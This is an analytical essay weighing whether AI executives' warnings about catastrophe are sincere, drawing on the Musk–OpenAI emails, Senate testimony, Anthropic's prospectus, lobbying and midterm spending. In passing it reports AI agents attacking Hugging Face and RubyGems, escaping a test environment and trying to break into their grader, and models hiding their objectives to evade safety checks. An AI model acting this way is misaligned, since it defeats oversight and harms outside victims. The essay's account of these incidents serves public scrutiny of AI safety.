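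The two sides were fighting about money and corporate structure, so their lawyers had little reason to publish passages about danger, except any that showed the other side privately mocking the risk. Musk would have gained a great deal from such an email by Altman, because it would have made OpenAI's mission look insincere. OpenAI would have gained as much from one by Musk. The archive contains neither, which is modest evidence that both men meant what they said.

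The evidence from these messages is only modest because the founders kept some subjects out of writing. In December 2018, Altman offered to talk to Musk about fundraising and hardware but said he "would prefer not to put either of those in email". Many of the messages are also partly redacted.

### What the founders wrote about danger

In February 2015, Altman publicly called superhuman AI probably the greatest threat to humanity's existence. On 25 May he wrote to Musk that he had considered whether anyone could stop humanity from developing AI and concluded "almost definitely not". If AI was coming anyway, he thought, it would be good for someone other than Google to build it first. He proposed a "Manhattan Project for AI" that would support regulation and pay its staff like a startup.

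This matches his public essay. It also shows how quickly he went from describing the danger to arguing that he should build the technology himself.

On 24 June, Altman told Musk that safety should be "a first-class requirement" of the new laboratory. The two had also been planning a public letter about regulation. Altman suggested holding it back until the laboratory was under way, then releasing it with a message beginning "now that we are doing this, I've been thinking a lot" about safety constraints. Musk replied, "Agree on all".

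That is the clearest example of strategic framing in the archive. Altman was choosing the moment when a call for regulation would attract the most support, and the proposed wording would have made the call sound like a result of the new project, when the letter had come first. He wasn't, however, proposing to say anything about the danger that he didn't believe.

Altman's emails to Musk were private, but they may still have been a sales pitch. Musk was rich and had been warning the public about AI since 2014, so a founder who wanted his money had good reason to sound worried. PC Gamer's *I read every document in the Musk vs Altman case* concluded that Musk's fears and his commitment to a nonprofit seemed sincere at the time, and that Altman appealed to them.

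Musk had less reason to perform for his own staff. On 22 February 2016, replying to Brockman's question about salaries, he wrote that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress" and that its victory would be "really bad news" because of its "one mind to rule the world philosophy". In these emails he mostly fears that the wrong people will control AI, whereas his public warnings had also been about the machines themselves.

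The founders were less frank about openness. On 2 January 2016 Musk forwarded an email from someone who had seen him and his colleagues praise open-source AI in interviews and thought open-sourcing it might make the world more dangerous. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, answered that OpenAI should become less open as it got closer to building AI. He added that sharing everything was the right strategy for the time being, "for recruitment purposes", and Musk replied "Yup".

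The public heard part of this fairly soon. In March, Brockman drafted an answer for a Wired fact-checker, saying that it might later be better not to share a dangerous technology immediately, but he did not mention recruitment.

### What they wrote about money and control

By the summer of 2017, OpenAI's founders doubted that a nonprofit could raise enough money for the computers they needed, and they began negotiating over a for-profit company. On 4 September, Brockman reported that Musk sounded "fairly non-negotiable" about owning 50 to 60% of it. On 13 September, Musk wrote that he would "unequivocally have initial control", though he expected this to change quickly as the board grew to 12 or 16 people.

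In April 2016, Musk had written, in reply to a New York Times query, that no one company or person should control AI, and that this was why he had helped create OpenAI. A temporary majority doesn't flatly contradict that, but his colleagues did not trust it to be temporary. On 20 September Sutskever and Brockman told him the plan gave him a path to "unilateral absolute control over the AGI". They pointed out that he had insisted on being chief executive so that everyone would know he was in charge, while saying he hated the job.

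In their email, Sutskever and Brockman were just as blunt about Altman. They wrote that they did not understand why the CEO title mattered so much to him, that his stated reasons had changed, and that they wanted to know whether AGI was truly his primary motivation. They still could not tell after working with him for almost two years, and an outsider reading his speeches is much less able to judge.

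They also admitted that they had let the prospect of making money within two or three years guide their decisions, and so had not objected to Musk's control, because they thought their shares were good enough. This is unusually direct evidence of financial interest shaping a judgement about AI safety. The two believed they were working for humanity, and noticed the problem only when they were about to sign.

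Musk answered that he had had enough and would stop funding OpenAI until they committed to staying. A few weeks before he left the board in February 2018, Brockman wrote to him, "Our biggest tool is the moral high ground."

### Private forecasts that outsiders can now check

If leaders' interests shape what they sincerely believe, their private forecasts should tend to be wrong in ways that suit them. A few forecasts in the archive are specific enough to test.

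| Date | Forecaster | Private forecast | Outcome | Whom the forecast suited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 July 2017 | Sutskever | Robotics "completely solved" and convincing chatbots within three years | Robotics is still unsolved, and ChatGPT took more than five years | OpenAI, which needed money |
| 31 January 2018 | Brockman | OpenAI on course to solve safety, "at least in broad strokes", within three years | OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in 2026 | OpenAI |
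| 1 February 2018 | Musk | Tesla the only path with any hope of rivalling Google | OpenAI became Google's rival without Tesla | Musk, who ran Tesla |

All three predictions were wrong in a convenient direction. Brockman's is the most worrying, because someone who expects to solve safety by 2021 has little reason to slow down in 2018.

(Musk's most quoted forecast does not belong in the table. In December 2018 he gave OpenAI a 0% chance of being relevant beside Google "without a dramatic change in execution and resources". OpenAI then started a for-profit arm and raised billions, so his condition no longer held.)

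Three forecasts are far too few to establish a bias, and people who work on new technology are often too optimistic about it whatever their finances. The forecasters could also have been exaggerating on purpose. Sutskever and Brockman sent their forecasts to the man funding them, and Musk sent his to people he hoped would attach OpenAI to Tesla, whereas agents in the company-valuation experiments gave their private estimates to researchers they had no need to impress.

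### Altman under oath

Sworn testimony should carry more weight than an interview, but Musk's lawyers spent much of their time on Altman's character. When one of them asked Altman whether he was an honest person, he said, "I believe so," then changed his answer to yes after the lawyer challenged his hesitation. The lawyer also raised earlier testimony in which Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, said Altman had told one person one thing and another person the opposite. Altman said repeatedly that he had not seen such testimony.

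Murati described what a colleague would see if Altman were framing things strategically. But she was complaining about his management in general, not about what he said on AI risk. The exchange does not show whether Altman believed the extinction statement when he signed it in 2023.

### What Anthropic told investors

Anthropic's leaders have made their most detailed legally binding statement about danger in the prospectus the company filed on 26 October 2026. Risk factors, the things that could harm the company and so its investors, take up 93 of its 335 pages, or 28%. In SpaceX's filing they take up 38 of more than 250 pages, according to Mint, or at most 15%, though SpaceX mostly sells rockets and satellite internet. Jay Ritter, who studies public offerings at the University of Florida, said in CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* that long lists of risks are common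 in such documents.

Most news reports quoted the phrase "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". The full sentence from Anthropic's SEC filing, quoted in ABC News' *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk* (2026), is more guarded. It begins "Concerns have been raised both within our organization" and by outsiders, then says that sufficiently advanced AI could pose such risks without appropriate safeguards. Anthropic reports the worry without quite saying that it shares it. Thezvi complains that the company mentions existential risk only briefly and in the passive voice, and argues that it plays down both the danger and its own willingness to pay for safety to sound like a normal business.

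The sentence also gives no probability or date, although Amodei has given both in public, in his 25% estimate and his September warning about a swarm of agents within six to twelve months. A month later, Anthropic told investors only that there was "a risk" that autonomous systems could "take harmful actions independently and at scale". So Amodei described the danger as imminent in public but was more cautious about timing in a document for which he could be sued, though this may be only because lawyers dislike unnecessary dates.

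Anthropic was more forthcoming about its existing models. It said they had already shown abilities that could meaningfully help someone build chemical or biological weapons, and that people had got around its safeguards. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, reports two further admissions. The models are getting better at circumventing some safety techniques, including by hiding their objectives, so the company's ability to measure whether they are safe "may decline". They also do a growing share of Anthropic's research, including safety research, so a badly behaved model could undermine the work meant to detect it.

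These are closer to statements against interest than the sentence about humanity, because they concern products that customers are paying for today. Anthropic also warned that it might discover dangerous abilities only after releasing a model and have to withdraw or retrain it "at significant expense", a safety measure that could cost shareholders money.

Anthropic also discussed present harms alongside catastrophic risks. The New Republic's *Anthropic’s Customers Are Also Its Test Subjects* quotes the company's admission that nobody fully understands how regular use affects mental health and cognitive development, and its warning that risks to children may be "particularly acute". Anthropic lists both kinds of harm when it has to be thorough, so its executives are choosing which to stress when they give speeches.

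### Why a risk factor is weaker evidence than it looks

*The State of AI*, a newsletter, argues that talking about existential risk had little downside for Anthropic for years and even helped its brand, whereas a risk factor carries legal liability. This argument is partly right. Investors who buy shares in a public offering can sue if the registration statement misstated an important fact or left out one it needed to include. They generally don't have to prove that the company meant to mislead them. Directors and the executives who sign can also be liable unless they show that they investigated with reasonable care.

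But this law punishes a company much more for saying too little than for warning too much. To use invented figures, if there is a one-in-a-thousand chance of an accident that would lead to a $5 billion lawsuit had the company never mentioned the risk, mentioning it is worth about $5 million to the company. If one more sentence among 93 pages deters hardly any buyers, a lawyer will add it whether or not the executives believe it, so readers can infer almost nothing from it about what the executives believe.

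The same caution weakens promises. The Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026) counted 42 uses of the term "Company Purpose", which means developing AI for humanity's benefit, but found that Anthropic also said it could not assure investors that it would achieve this. Neither that disclaimer nor the warnings can safely be read as a confession. Amodei may not have chosen the wording, either. Weeks before the filing, Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* (2026) raised the question of how law firms would phrase the end of civilization, with Wilson Sonsini representing Anthropic and Cooley and Wachtell representing OpenAI.

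The threat of shareholder lawsuits also gives Anthropic a strong reason to disclose the risk of smaller disasters, such as a cyberattack or a poisoning. It gives the company hardly any reason to disclose the risk of human extinction, because no shareholders would be alive to sue.

Statements about what has happened deserve more trust than statements about what may happen. A company can mislead investors by saying its safeguards "may" fail when they already have, so its lawyers have to find out what happened. Anthropic's admissions about what its models have done are therefore fairly reliable as facts, even if they offer little evidence of how frightened anyone is.

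However, Anthropic's lawyers were not just over-warning out of habit or copying a standard paragraph, because other AI companies warn about much less. Only two of the 13 large general-purpose developers in Saeri and colleagues' review acknowledged misalignment. SpaceX warned investors about a present harm, that the "Spicy" and "Unhinged" modes of xAI's chatbot, Grok, could produce explicit or abusive content.

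Anthropic's lawyers may have had little choice but to include the warning in the prospectus. Amodei had spoken publicly of a 25% chance of disaster, so omitting the subject would have made it easy for investors to sue. Because his speeches help explain why the warning is there, the prospectus does not independently confirm them. Meta's lawyers don't face this problem, since Zuckerberg has never given a figure like that.

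### What the record can settle for each leader

Musk has the best private record. His 2016 emails make it very hard to believe that he invented his fear for an audience. But they don't show whether his belief was sincere or shaped by self-interest, because the remedy he favoured in 2017 and 2018 was control by himself or Tesla. His published texts with Zuckerberg are of little use here. SFist describes them as showing the two men apparently conspiring against OpenAI, which competes with both.

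The emails are evidence that Altman was sincerely concerned about AI risk in 2015 and planned carefully when to express that concern. They do not cover the period when he testified to Congress and signed the extinction statement. His October 2022 messages with Musk are about OpenAI's $20 billion valuation and whether Musk should have shares.

Far fewer of Amodei's private statements are available. A message he sent to Anthropic's staff leaked in 2025, but it was about whether to take money from Gulf states, so it shows more about how he weighs funding against principle than about how near he thinks catastrophe is. He had to sign the prospectus as chief executive, which makes him answerable for it but doesn't show what he would say without lawyers reading. This evidence doesn't rule out any of the three explanations of his warnings.

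Zuckerberg's only well-documented private conversation about AI danger is the 2014 dinner at which he tried to calm Musk. By 2016 he was saying much the same in public, calling fears of AI far-fetched and less likely to come true than disasters from disease or violence. That consistency suggests he wasn't secretly frightened, though he may have persuaded himself of a view that suited Facebook.

No comparable collection of private messages exists for Huang or Hassabis. In the OpenAI emails, Musk, Sutskever and Brockman said they feared an "AGI dictatorship" under Hassabis. They were building a competitor to his company at the time, so their description of him calls for as much caution as his own statements about himself.

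## Whether statements change when interests change

OpenAI's early emails show what its founders told each other before they had much of a business. For later years, the best check is to compare what leaders said when their companies needed different things. If a leader's position changed with the company's interests while the evidence stayed the same, the leader was probably framing the risks strategically or reasoning towards a convenient answer. A leader seems more sincere when following the evidence goes against the company's interests. Since 2023, however, AI systems have become more capable while AI companies have become more valuable, so the most useful moments are the few when the evidence and the company's interests favored different positions.

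### Altman's three positions

On 16 May 2023 Altman asked the Senate to regulate his industry. According to Fox News' *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman invites federal regulation on artificial intelligence*, he said he would create an agency that "licenses any effort above a certain scale of capabilities" and could take the licence away. His written testimony, *Testimony before the U.S. Senate* (Altman, 2023), was calmer. It compared OpenAI's models to auto-complete and had separate sections on privacy, children's safety and disinformation.

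On 8 May 2025, Altman gave the Senate nearly the opposite of the advice he had given at the first hearing. Lima-Strong (2025), in *Transcript*, reports that he called proposals to make developers vet their systems before release "disastrous". When senators asked whether the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a government agency, should set standards for AI, he answered, "I don't think we need it. It can be helpful." Marcus (2025), who had testified with Altman at the first hearing, called the change an about-face in *Two Years Ago Today in AI History*.

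Altman's third position developed over the summer of 2026. In July, Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI had made "many changes" during talks with the Trump administration before releasing its GPT-5.6 models to the public. On 3 September, Altman confirmed in Axios' *Altman raises stakes on government scrutiny as AI advances* (2026) that the administration had also reviewed OpenAI's next model, Astra. The review was voluntary, but he expected such reviews to matter more as models improved. When he agreed with Amodei on 12 September that "we need to pace the frontier", he was already accepting something close to the prior approval he had opposed.

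| | May 2023 | May 2025 | September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position | License the most powerful models | No compulsory approval before release | Slow the most advanced work and let in outside evaluators |
| Money and structure | New multibillion-dollar investment from Microsoft; nonprofit control and capped profits | Up to $40 billion in new investment; a three-day-old plan to remove the profit cap | Confidential filing for a share sale in June, then a delay |
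| Competition | GPT-4 ahead of its rivals | DeepSeek, a Chinese company, close behind | Roughly level with Anthropic |
| Politics | Biden in office; senators discussing how to rein AI in | Trump in office; senators discussing how to beat China | Trump opposed to a slowdown; midterm elections two months away |

New evidence of danger does not explain the 2025 reversal well. AI systems were much more capable than in 2023, so someone who wanted licences above a certain level of capability had more reason to ask for them. But the politics had changed. Tech Brew (2025) noted that Altman was speaking in the same building "with another political party in power". In *A Live Look at the Senate AI Hearing*, thezvi guesses that Altman was representing his business and fitting in with the mood.

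Altman may also have opposed licences in good faith. A US licence requirement would slow OpenAI without binding DeepSeek, which could worry someone who feared a Chinese lead more than an American accident. He could have changed his mind about licences while fearing catastrophe as much as ever. But the argument about China also suited OpenAI's commercial interests, since it was raising tens of billions of dollars for data centres.

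By September 2026, Altman was describing the danger itself more starkly. In November 2023 he had doubted that humanity would go extinct. Business Standard's *No IPO in 2026, firm to prioritise safety* (2026) quotes him as saying it was unacceptable to take "like a 10% chance of killing everybody by the end of the decade", though he did not say that 10% was his own estimate. According to Fortune's *Sam Altman on the burden of leading OpenAI amid AI safety concerns* (2026), he called the agents' escape from their test environment OpenAI's biggest wake-up call. He now also wanted the United States and China to cooperate on safety rules. Sixteen months earlier, he had told the Senate how important it was for America to lead.

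Altman's explanation for postponing OpenAI's share sale deserves more suspicion. In the same interview he said that, given everything happening with safety, this would be an "ill-advised moment" to go public. But Hürriyet Daily News' *OpenAI will not go public this year* (2026) cites a New York Times report from June, a month before the attack on Hugging Face, that OpenAI was already leaning towards waiting until 2027. According to Exame's *Altman diz que IPO da OpenAI em 2026 seria "imprudente"* (2026), one consideration in June was SpaceX's share sale, after which the price rose and then slumped. Altman may well have cared about safety too, but he gave the public a safety reason for a delay that OpenAI already favoured on commercial grounds.

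He also kept looking for money. The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* (2026) cites Reuters sources who said OpenAI was hurrying in October to secure commitments from private investors before Anthropic's shares went on sale.

### Amodei and Musk

Amodei has changed his mind about slowing down. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) writes that a pause "made little sense" in 2023, when models could not act coherently in the world or deceive anyone very well. He compares studying their dangers then to learning human psychology from experiments on bacteria. He considers today's models worth studying, so extra time would be useful. That fits his July 2023 remark that the long-term risks were "not going to happen tomorrow".

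It also fits Anthropic's interests at both dates. In 2023 the company had just released its first model and needed to catch up with OpenAI. Karpf (2026) points out in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that by September 2026 it was winning the race and had reported two profitable quarters in a row. A company in the lead usually loses less from a slowdown than one that is behind. Amodei writes that a coordinated slowdown would give developers time "without sacrificing commercial advantage".

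Amodei was warning that the danger was imminent before he called for a slowdown. In January 2026 he warned Axios readers of a "real danger" of civilisation-level damage, almost ten months before Anthropic's shares began trading and six months before the attack on Hugging Face. In another essay, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he compared political institutions to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a full day to say hello. The January warning came too early for either the summer's incidents or the final weeks of the share sale to explain his alarm, although a company may prepare for a share sale long before it files anything.

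Musk's position in 2023 is easier to criticise. xAI was incorporated in Nevada on 9 March, 13 days before the date on the pause letter he signed that month. It had no model to pause, so a six-month halt would have disrupted it little and given it time to hire researchers and buy chips. Perhaps Musk sincerely wanted a pause and started a company because he expected other AI companies to refuse. The public didn't learn of the conflict of interest until after he had signed.

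His estimate of the danger stayed between 10 and 20% from October 2024 to September 2026, while his business changed and his wealth grew enormously. This is modest evidence that the estimate doesn't depend on his fortune, though such a vague figure is easy to repeat.

Musk endorsed Amodei's essay with the words "Dario is right". He used to be a vocal critic of Anthropic, according to The Indian Express' *Should frontier AI development slow down?*. Anthropic buys from his data centres, according to International Business Times' *Rivals Sam Altman and Elon Musk Rally Behind Dario Amodei's Call*. This gives him a reason to be polite about Amodei but no obvious reason to support a slowdown.

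### September 2026, day by day

The calls for a slowdown began at OpenAI, two days before Coxon resigned from Anthropic. On Sunday 6 September, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that he feared nobody was prepared for the consequences of continued rapid growth in machine intelligence. He asked for a coordinated slowdown and government intervention, according to RMF24's Polish report *„Igrają z naszym życiem”. Matematyk bije na alarm ws. sztucznej inteligencji*.

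Coxon, who was 27, announced his resignation on Tuesday 8 September. He had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic working on pretraining, the first stage of building a model. Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, stresses that he did not call the companies' safety work fake. He thought it too weak for the competitive pressure on it, and he did not think private companies should make such decisions alone. He also anticipated the accusation that would follow. The people building AI earnestly believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, he wrote, and "This is not a marketing stunt." (Nairametrics' *Anthropic researcher quits, warns AI labs are ‘gambling with our lives’* (2026) quotes the thread at length.)

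OpenAI announced on the same day that an unreleased model had solved Navier–Stokes, a famous problem in mathematics. Altman later said he had not expected this so soon.

On Wednesday 9 September, Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on making AI systems act as their makers intend, publicly replied that "Jacob is correct here". He put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade above 10%. He believed Anthropic was trying its best but wrote that it had no plan yet for making superintelligence safe and was "not clearly on track" to find one. The same day, Paul Christiano, who once led similar research at OpenAI, joined Anthropic's board. Axios quotes him as expecting that people would "permanently lose control" of superintelligence without better methods.

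Early that week, Altman told OpenAI's staff that the company was considering a slowdown, according to a Bloomberg report that Exame cites. On Friday 11 September, he gave Fortune the interview about safety and the delayed share sale. *Sam Altman addresses AI doomsday fears in new interview* (Shontell, 2026) reports that Altman alluded to a pact with other companies to slow down and said he would stand up to investors if he had to stop development. The same day, OpenAI confirmed that its agents had targeted a second site, RubyGems, a couple of months before they attacked Hugging Face.

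Amodei's essay, published on 12 September, proposed three steps: outside evaluators with the same access as employees, coordination among companies in democratic countries, and an attempt at a global agreement. Anthropic immediately committed to the first. Altman and Musk agreed within hours, and Altman promised to let evaluators into OpenAI too. Hassabis and Nadella also backed the essay.

The next day Altman added that the companies need not wait for legislation or an exemption from competition law, which Amodei had requested. On 14 September Trump said the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. According to *Dario Is Right* (Grech, 2026), neither Altman nor Musk had publicly defended the plan against Trump by 17 September. Their silence is weak evidence that their support for the plan was insincere. Later that month OpenAI's representatives told reporters that they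 had talked with Anthropic and Google about pausing development.

The former congressman Adam Kinzinger found the speed of the agreement suspicious, because competitors "don't agree that fast unless the deal is good for all of them". But Pachocki had asked for a slowdown six days before the essay, and Altman wrote that pacing had been a main topic at OpenAI for weeks. These earlier discussions help explain the quick agreement, though they would also be expected if the companies were forming a cartel.

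### Fear marketing, or a frightening summer

Axios reports that many people saw Hubinger's post as either a blunder or deliberate fear marketing, because Anthropic was about to sell shares. The Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound alarm on AI safety* quotes Harrison Rolfes, an analyst at the research firm PitchBook, who told the Associated Press that the companies were "using the safety as the reason" to wall off their industry. He thought they were trying to win over investors before the share sales and the midterm elections.

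Huang suggested more narrowly that the laboratories were stressing security because they planned to sell security products. "What better way to create demand than to create a problem?" he asked at a conference. Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian company Cohere, accused the leading companies of wanting a cartel, and Sacks told them to stop pretending that their motives were purely altruistic.

Amodei says two developments changed his mind. The first was that AI had been speeding up the work of building better AI since about the summer. The second was that in July OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, which nobody had told them to do, and tried to break into the program that was grading them. He argued that more capable agents with the same faults could have caused a catastrophe. Days after OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic revealed that three versions of Claude had similarly broken into three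 organisations' systems during tests, after a configuration error gave them internet access.

These incidents had outside victims, so the companies did not invent them for investors. An honest observer had good reason to be more worried in September than in May. But an executive who wanted to frighten investors also had stronger evidence to cite by then, so the timing of the warnings doesn't show which motive was behind them.

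The content of the warnings is more informative. A good advertisement would present the technology as powerful and the company as able to control it. Amodei comes fairly close to that in his essay, where he describes Anthropic as able to develop AI carefully and still succeed commercially. Hubinger does not, because he told the public that his employer has no plan for preventing extinction. That is unlikely to help sell its shares, and it gives regulators and future plaintiffs something to quote. Coxon's resignation was also poor marketing, because he accused Anthropic of acting irresponsibly.

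Any effect of the warnings on the share price is hard to find. Axios already mentioned a possible $2 trillion valuation in the week of Hubinger's post. According to The Paypers, prospective buyers still thought up to $2 trillion was fair in early October. They cut their estimates to between $1.4 trillion and $1.5 trillion after Anthropic briefed them on its finances, and cut them again when technology shares fell on 5 November. One analyst told WGCU that people were worried about an AI bubble and whether the spending would pay off. Warnings of extinction seem to have mattered much less, though Amodei could not have known that in September.

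The companies' interests are easier to see in the solution they proposed. Conrad Stosz used to lead the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the government office that tests AI models. He pointed out that the companies were promising to choose their own evaluators and set the terms of the audits, rather than asking for more oversight from that office. Amodei did ask governments to require embedded evaluators at other leading companies, which goes beyond self-regulation. Still, a leader who sincerely feared catastrophe could prefer the remedy that left his company in charge.

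News' *Anthropic shares rise over 30% in market debut* (2026) reports that on the day the shares began trading, Amodei again warned that people could lose control of AI, and promised not to bend to "business or political pressure". If he warned mainly to sell the shares, he should warn less now that Anthropic has sold them. Shareholders would seem to influence what he says if he softens only when the share price falls.

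### OpenAI's complaint about alarm in April

Five months before Altman's remark about killing everybody, OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, asked the industry to stop frightening people. *OpenAI policy chief says AI companies ‘need to do a much better’* (Angelo, 2026) reports that Lehane called some of the talk about AI "not necessarily responsible" and said such ideas "do have consequences". He criticised both those who promised a life of leisure in beachside homes and the "doomers", who he said had a dark view of humanity. He noted that some extreme predictions had not come true and wanted companies to explain how AI would benefit ordinary families.

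Lehane had a serious safety reason to object. The week before, a 20-year-old man had allegedly thrown a petrol bomb at the gate of Altman's home, and police found a manifesto that warned of human extinction and threatened murder. But OpenAI also had a commercial reason to want a calmer public. A recent NBC News poll had found that 26% of American voters viewed AI positively and 46% viewed it negatively. People were also resisting new data centres.

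Lehane's complaint counts against the fear-marketing theory. If frightening talk attracted investors, April would have been a good time for it, because OpenAI filed confidentially for a share sale two months later. But Lehane, who was in charge of the company's relations with governments, thought the talk was doing harm.

The change by September has at least two plausible causes. First, OpenAI's own agents had escaped, which made some of the doomers' predictions look more credible than Lehane had allowed. Second, the escape gave OpenAI a new interest in presenting the danger as a problem for the whole industry, because otherwise it might look uniquely careless. Altman's call for common standards across the industry presented the danger that way, whether or not he intended it. Lehane might say that warning about a specific accident is different from predicting doom in general, but Altman also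 spoke of a 10% chance of killing everybody, which was not the tone Lehane had recommended.

### People who left

When researchers leave an AI company, their interests change suddenly while the technology stays about the same. If the job was causing their opinion, they should start saying something different soon afterwards.

| Person | Left | What he gave up | View of catastrophic risk before leaving | View afterwards |
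|---|---|---|---|---|
| Geoffrey Hinton | Google, May 2023 | A senior job, at 75 | Newly worried | Still worried |
| Daniel Kokotajlo | OpenAI, 2024 | His job; he also risked losing his shares | Worried | Still worried |
| Yann LeCun | Meta, late 2025 | A senior job and a large research budget | Dismissive | Still dismissive |
| Jacob Coxon | Anthropic, September 2026 | His job and his career in AI | Worried | Still worried |

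Hinton told The New York Times that he had once thought machines smarter than people were at least 30 to 50 years away, but no longer did. He changed his mind while Google was still paying him, so leaving did not cause the change. He said he left so that he could talk about the dangers of AI without considering the effect on Google. His employer's interests had apparently limited what he said in public without determining what he believed. He gave up relatively little by leaving, as he was old enough to retire anyway.

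Kokotajlo risked more when he refused to sign an agreement not to criticise OpenAI. He expected the refusal to cost him shares that made up most of his family's wealth, but OpenAI later said it would not take them. He now runs an AI safety organisation, so he has an interest in people taking the danger seriously, but he was writing about the risks before he joined OpenAI. He advised Coxon before the resignation. He also shares some of the critics' suspicion of the companies, whose talk in September he described to the Associated Press as a way to "dissipate and redirect" the political will to act.

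According to RMF24, Coxon moved from OpenAI to Anthropic in 2026 because of its reputation for safety, then left after deciding that it too was racing. He had been there less than a year, so he probably gave up most of the shares he expected to receive, and he left two months before the public could buy them. The Wall Street Journal called him one of the first people to leave Anthropic over such fears. His colleagues may have had more faith in the company than he did, but they also had a large financial reason to wait until November.

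LeCun's case is the most useful for judging reassurances about AI risk. He kept dismissing catastrophe after he left Meta, which suggests he wasn't doing so only to protect the company's freedom to publish its models. But his new company also gives him a stake in the question.

None of the four people in the table reversed his opinion after leaving. That makes it unlikely that they were repeating a company position they privately rejected. It is weaker evidence against motivated reasoning, because a bias acquired in a role can outlast it. The four are also an unusual sample, since such tables leave out researchers who leave quietly or who stay and change their minds.

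Comparing Coxon with Hubinger is better than comparing one person's statements before and after their interests change. They worked at the same company in the same week, when Coxon resigned and Hubinger stayed. They agreed about the danger but disagreed about their employer, where a stake in the company should bias belief most. Coxon said that neither company was acting responsibly, while Hubinger believed Anthropic was trying its best. Their beliefs may instead have influenced whether they kept their stake, since a researcher who has lost faith in his company is more likely to resign.

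### Company and university researchers

A large survey would be better evidence than a handful of departures. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace et al., 2024) surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues. The median respondent gave a 5% chance of AI causing extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. This shows that the concern extends well beyond executives, but because the figure combines people from universities and companies, it doesn't show whether a company salary increases or reduces that concern.

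In a survey of 1,013 American AI experts, published in April 2025, the Pew Research Center asked whether businesses would develop AI responsibly. Experts at universities were more doubtful than those at companies. This is the same pattern as with Coxon and Hubinger, in a much larger sample, but Pew asked about trust in companies, not about the chance of catastrophe.

Even a direct comparison of risk estimates from company researchers and academics would be hard to interpret. Company researchers see unreleased models, so greater worry among them could reflect better information. Safety teams recruit people who already fear AI, while other teams may put such people off. Many academics receive money from AI companies or hope to work for them, so they have a financial interest too. A better survey would ask the same researchers the same question before and after they changed employers, and compare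 them with colleagues who stayed.

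## Whether leaders' actions cost them anything

Researchers who quit an AI company give up a salary and often shares. Leaders who stay can also show what they believe, by giving up sales, speed or control to reduce a danger they have warned about. Such a sacrifice is evidence of their beliefs only if a leader who didn't fear the danger would probably not have made it. Most of what AI leaders have done since 2023 fails that test. The clearest exception is Anthropic's refusal to let the US military use its models without restriction, but that dispute was about surveillance and weapons, not human extinction.

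### Lobbying on particular laws

Lobbying shows what a company wants when a rule might bind it. In June 2023, a month after Altman asked the Senate to license powerful models, TIME's *OpenAI Lobbied the E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation* revealed that OpenAI had been asking European officials for lighter rules. In a September 2022 document that TIME obtained from the European Commission, OpenAI argued that GPT-3 was not a high-risk system by itself. The draft AI Act placed heavy duties on high-risk systems, so OpenAI stood to save money by avoiding the label. The version the European Parliament approved that June did not treat general-purpose models as inherently high-risk.

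OpenAI gave up very little by lobbying over the European rules, and almost any company would have done the same. The lobbying doesn't directly contradict Altman's testimony, since he wanted licences only for models above a certain level of capability. But those rules dealt largely with present harms such as biased hiring, so OpenAI seems to have been more comfortable with rules for future models than for the ones it was selling.

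California's SB 1047 was a harder test because it dealt with catastrophic risk and would have applied to the companies' next models, those costing more than $100 million to train. OpenAI opposed it in 2024, arguing that such rules should come from the federal government. That was a reasonable argument, but when Altman testified about federal rules in May 2025, he also opposed compulsory federal vetting.

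Musk supported SB 1047, although xAI was building models large enough for the bill to cover. He was also suing OpenAI, so he had some reason to favor a law that burdened it. Anthropic first asked the legislature to weaken the bill, particularly the state's power to act before any harm had occurred. After lawmakers made some of the changes, Amodei told the governor that the benefits probably outweighed the costs. That is weak support from someone who has put the chance of disaster at between 10% and 25%, though he may simply have thought the original bill was badly drafted.

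Anthropic later supported California's transparency law, which took effect in January 2026. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Gives $40 Million to AI Regulation Group* (2026) quotes the company as saying it had backed new transparency laws in several states and that transparency alone was no longer enough. Supporting these laws involved little sacrifice for Anthropic, because it already published much of what they require.

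Amodei's proposal of June 2026 could hurt Anthropic more. He wanted governments to have the power to block the release of dangerous models and outside auditors to carry out compulsory testing, according to Hindustan Times' *Why Anthropic doubled its AI policy funding to $40 million*. By July the US government had briefly shut down two of Anthropic's models over security concerns, so Amodei had reason to expect officials to use such a power against Anthropic. A strategic leader might still want the law if he expected competitors to fail the tests more often. The proposal has not hurt Anthropic so far, because Congress has not passed it.

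### Political spending

AI money reached both sides of the 2026 midterm elections through super PACs, committees that can spend unlimited sums supporting or attacking candidates. Leading the Future supports light federal rules and opposes strict state ones. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Public First started a few months later to counter it. The totals below come from NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*.

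| Group | Backers include | Spending | Candidates elected to Congress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public First | Amodei, who gave $1 million | more than $63 million | 10 of 17 |
| Leading the Future | Brockman, who gave $25 million, and Andreessen | at least $54 million | 41 of 48, with two races undecided |

Leading the Future has the better record partly because many of the candidates it chose were running in safe seats. The two groups fought hardest over Alex Bores, the architect of New York's AI law, in a Democratic primary for Congress. Public First spent $15 million supporting him and Leading the Future spent $8 million opposing him, and he lost.

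*What AI companies want for their midterm millions* (Stan, 2026) describes Leading the Future as backed by OpenAI, but Sledge traces the money to OpenAI's president, Brockman, and to its investors. This matters for judging Altman, who did not make the donation. Still, OpenAI was calling for mandatory national rules in September 2026, after its president had paid for a campaign against lawmakers who write strict ones.

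The $25 million Brockman gave was less than 0.1% of the value of his stake in OpenAI, and lighter rules could earn him many times that amount. He had planned to give another $25 million but dropped the plan after employees protested about the Bores race. That decision is better evidence of the staff's beliefs than of his own.

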